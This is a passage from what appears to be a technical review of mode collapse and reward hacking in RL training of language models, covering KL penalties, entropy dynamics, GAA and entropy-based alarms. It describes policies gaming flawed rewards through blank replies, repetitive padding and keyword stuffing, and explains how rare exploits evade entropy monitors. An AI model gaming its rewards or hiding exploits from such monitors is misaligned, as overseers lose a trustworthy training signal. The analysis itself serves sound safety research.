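*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. This preserves variety, but the template would still make up half of the responses and each ordinary answer one sixth.

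### What the KL penalty changes

The formula that explained the length-only results gives the best policy under a KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this formula to the four responses.

| β | Template's share | Average reward | Response entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
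| Before training | 1% | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.57 | 25% | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 2.94 | 0.18 |

Entropy rises at first because the template starts out rare, and making it more common evens out the four probabilities. It peaks when the four are equal and returns to its starting value only when the template makes up about 58% of responses, so someone waiting for a drop in entropy would notice this exploit very late.

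*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the policy's entropy and a term that favours responses that are likely under the reference model. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be negligible. At β = 0.1, the three ordinary answers together have a probability of about 1 in 5 million.

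The penalty is also much smaller for some collapses than for others. If a policy always gives a response that originally had probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for the template but only 1.1 for one of the ordinary answers. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this form of KL divergence penalises text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of other valid text. A policy can therefore collapse onto a shortcut that the reference model already uses without incurring a high penalty.

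The KL penalty may be why stock phrases seem more common than identical responses. If the reference model's token entropy averages 0.5 nats, always giving one typical 200-token answer produces a KL divergence of about 100 nats, which lowers the reward by 5 points at β = 0.05. Always using an opening that appeared in 10% of the reference model's responses adds 2.3 nats, which lowers the reward by about 0.12 points.

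### When many responses tie

Suppose the template has 1,000 rewordings that split its original 1% probability and all score 3. At β = 0.25, their combined probability still rises to 97%, but response entropy rises from 1.21 nats to 6.86, so the policy is less predictable than before.

Rewards for length create many such ties, as in the length-only experiment, and there are far more possible long answers than short ones.

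He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a theorem about a reward of 1 for any response that gives the policy's own most common answer and 0 for any other. In their formula for the limit, the final answer becomes certain, but the responses that give it keep their original probabilities relative to one another. The working can therefore still vary, although they describe the result as convergence to a deterministic policy.

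Training doesn't always preserve ties in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the one before it. The reward depended on whether the output was valid. With β = 0.02 and eight random base models, 99.6% of outputs became valid on average, but average entropy fell to 0.23.

A policy that matched the optimum formula would preserve the variety of valid outputs, but these policies were too simple to do so without also producing invalid ones. The bigram policy that best covered the target distribution produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Large language models are far more flexible, so the effect may be weaker for them.

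### How training reduces entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analysed how entropy changes during training. For a small update, the change is approximately

ΔH = −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

Here a is a possible next token, π(a) is its probability, and Δz(a) is the change in its logit, the number from which the model calculates that probability. With policy-gradient algorithms, this covariance is proportional to a covariance that uses the token's advantage, which measures how much better than average its outcome is. Entropy falls if the tokens with high advantages are already likely and rises if they are unlikely.

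If we treat each response in the four-response example as a single choice, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is −0.07 before training, so entropy rises. When the template's share reaches 90%, the covariance is +0.59, so entropy falls.

In Cui and colleagues' experiments on reasoning tasks, the covariance was mostly positive. Entropy dropped sharply early in training and kept falling.

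Sampling adds a feedback loop, because the policy can learn only from responses it produces. If a feature appears in 1% of responses and GRPO samples eight per prompt, about 8% of the groups will contain it. If the feature appears in 25% of responses, about 90% of the groups will contain it, so training has many more chances to reinforce it. The signal weakens again when nearly every response in a group has the feature.

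A feature that earns a bonus on every prompt can also receive a more consistent update. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts, and a stock opening pushes the parameters in the same direction on each one with a strength of 0.1. These pushes add up to 6.4. Better content might give a push of 0.5 on each prompt, but if the directions are unrelated, the pushes combine to only about 0.5 × √64, or 4. Real improvements share some directions, so the example exaggerates the contrast. Singhal and colleagues suggested a similar reason for the outsized influence of easy, length-biased pairs.

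Some evidence suggests that a loss of variety on some prompts can spread to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer different answers than the original model to questions it had not yet solved, even though it had found no correct answers to them for training to reinforce. The paper attributes this to the model's narrower choices on the questions it had solved.

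### When confidence is the reward

Low entropy is least surprising when the reward depends on the model's confidence. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with several rewards computed from the model's own probabilities. Different rewards led to opposite kinds of length manipulation.

One reward was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, but 100 such tokens give less than 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers.

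Another reward favoured low average token entropy, and the model padded its answers with repeated text. If a response has 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each, adding 300 copied tokens at 0.01 nats each cuts the average from 0.5 to 0.13.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four confidence-based rewards. In the main runs, average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Separate runs varied the number of responses sampled per prompt. With 16 responses, three of the four rewards instead drove the length to between 8,000 and 8,180 tokens, just under the limit of 8,192. The paper lists the same default settings for both sets of runs and doesn't explain the difference.

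The paper's "trajectory entropy" is an average per token, and it was close to zero when responses reached maximum length. Multiplying it by length estimates the entropy of the whole response. For one of the rewards, 0.005 nats per token over 8,180 tokens gives about 41 nats, compared with about 7,700 early in the main runs. For the short outputs, the total was roughly 70 to 220 nats. The entropy of the whole response therefore fell steeply whether responses became longer or shorter.

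These results show that length manipulation can accompany a collapse in entropy, but they are weak evidence about RLHF because neither Jin and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues used a learned reward model. Jin and colleagues also rewarded confidence directly.

### Blank replies and wedding parties

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) provides a clearer example with a learned reward. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B against a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution and had learned from labelled examples. Around iteration 30, response length dropped sharply and KL divergence rose. The policy began to give empty or extremely short replies, such as two line breaks, whatever the question. The paper doesn't report their entropy, but if nearly every reply was blank, all three kinds must have been low.

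That exploit did not appear when the researchers trained the process reward model without labels, although other reward hacking did. The exploit therefore depended on what the reward model had learned.

Better-known examples involve policies that keep returning to one subject. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, relays an account from the researcher Paul Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. The model's continuation of any passage of fiction ended up at a wedding party. It usually made a plausible transition, but at least once it inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

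The post introduces the story as "something like this" and gives no samples or measurements. If the story is accurate, the variety of topics across prompts fell sharply, but the wording may still have varied. A sentiment reward scores only how positive the text sounds, so the same subject can get the highest score on every prompt. A reward for answering the user's question would be less likely to favour a single subject.

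Most of janus's post is about another model, text-davinci-002, which gave very similar answers when asked "Are bugs real?" and often assigned more than 99% probability to the next token. Janus first attributed this to RLHF, then added a correction after several sources reported that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. Near-deterministic output can therefore arise without RLHF or any exploit of a reward model.

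### A remedy that targets the likeliest token

Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF (GAA), released in 2024, is a remedy based on the intuition that a single token shouldn't raise the reward enormously. Good writing usually depends on many choices, so a token with an unusually high advantage may be a shortcut to high reward.

GAA is a modification of PPO that estimates the advantage of the greedy token (the policy's most likely token) at each position. If this advantage is far above the average for sampled tokens, GAA weakens the normal update and makes the greedy token less likely. The correction is stronger if the policy already gives that token a high probability.

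The developer tested GAA on GPT-2 small with a deliberately flawed reward. A sentiment classifier normally scored responses between about −0.5 and 0.5, but any response containing "Nietzsche" received 1.0. Every response continued the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". The developer trained 50 policies with GAA and 50 with ordinary RLHF.

The word appeared in 85% of responses from the ordinary policies and 26% of those from the GAA policies. The GAA policies stayed below a reward of 0.5 for most of training but began to exploit the bonus near the end. On the original classifier, without the bonus, the two groups scored about the same.

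GAA therefore reduced keyword stuffing without lowering sentiment. But the classifier also detected no harm from the extra mentions of Nietzsche, so the test doesn't show that GAA improved the text. The developer suspected that a human reader would have disliked the repetition.

The groups also did not differ significantly in entropy, although one used the rewarded word more than three times as often as the other. This counts somewhat against the claim that entropy distinguishes a hacking policy.

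In a separate test, the reward rose by 1 each time the word appeared, and the policies learned to repeat it constantly. The developer then made small changes to the final layer of ten such policies. Changes in one direction sharply reduced their reward, whereas the reward of policies trained without this flaw barely changed. This suggests that shortcuts occupy narrow peaks in the reward, but the evidence comes from a small model and an artificial flaw.

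GAA also took about 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to train. It may work less well when the reward model prefers long answers or lists, because hundreds of tokens can each add a little to the reward without any one standing out.

### Exploits that leave entropy high

A feature can count as an exploit even if the policy uses it in only some answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, lists went from 8% to about 50% of answers. The entropy of whether an answer is a list therefore rose from 0.28 to 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two formats. The goblin episode involved a much rarer habit. If a word goes from 1 in 10,000 answers to 3 in 10,000, the entropy of whether it appears rises by about 0.002 nats, far too little to notice in a training log.

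In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso assume that the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose a nonsensical response scores 10,000 and has a probability of 1 in a million. Making it appear once in 1,000 responses raises the average reward by about 10 points, while the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. The other 999 responses can be as varied and useful as before, so average quality barely changes, and neither token entropy nor response entropy would reveal the exploit.

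Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of such errors in two public reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search couldn't cover every sequence, so it doesn't rule out rare exploits.

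The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as PAR's sigmoid, makes unlimited gains impossible.

Ordinary gaps in the data can also cause reward hacking at a small divergence, so staying close to the starting model does not reliably prevent it. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies this problem in DPO and related methods. Labellers sometimes pick the worse of two responses by chance, and if a poor response appears in only one comparison, that mistake can be enough to make it look good. The paper constructs cases with three possible responses in which such errors make the trained policy lose more than 0.15 points on a 0-to-1 scale, with a probability of at least about 10%.

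### What an entropy alarm can detect

A sharp drop in average token entropy can be a sign that a policy is repeating itself or giving nearly identical responses. Verma's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends logging entropy from the first step. In one run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

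But good training lowers entropy too. A model that learns the correct answer to a maths problem should stop giving several wrong ones. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula R = −a·e^H + b to performance R and entropy H, where a and b are constants. In this formula, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with real programming tests, ordinary GRPO ended at 15.4% accuracy with a trajectory entropy of about 0.92. A run with more updates per batch and a different clipping limit reached 17.7% with an entropy of 0.66.

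Entropy can also fall because of the learning algorithm. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from PPO's clipping among the proposed causes. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. This favours likely tokens whether or not the reward is flawed.

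Earlier training stages can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a family of models at several stages, scoring the variety of phrases in responses to the same prompt. On one news-summarisation dataset, the score fell from 1.04 to 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The final instruction-following model scored 0.79.

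An entropy alarm can also fail to trigger when outputs lose variety. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies flow models, which generate outputs by gradually transforming noise. The amount of noise was fixed, so policy entropy stayed constant throughout training, even as the outputs became more alike. Language models' entropy isn't fixed in this way, but averaging can hide a drop in it. If the first five tokens of a 300-token response each go from 2 nats to 0, they become completely predictable, but the average over the whole response falls only from 0.5 nats to 0.47, a drop of less than 7%.

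Measuring entropy separately at each position would reveal that change. It could still miss a policy that has one fixed opening for each prompt but different openings across prompts, or mistake it for a policy that uses the same template for every prompt. Counting openings, formats and phrases across many prompts would distinguish the two policies. Comparing those counts with the reference model's could also reveal habits that are becoming more common while entropy rises.

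Another approach looks for unusual responses instead of predictable ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's internal representation of each response with those of responses written before reinforcement learning. It flags a response if fewer than, for example, 1% of those earlier responses would be expected to be as far from the typical one, and tracks the share it flags during training. This could catch strings of jargon even if they vary widely. It would probably miss a stock opening that looks normal in each individual answer, and it might flag a real improvement.
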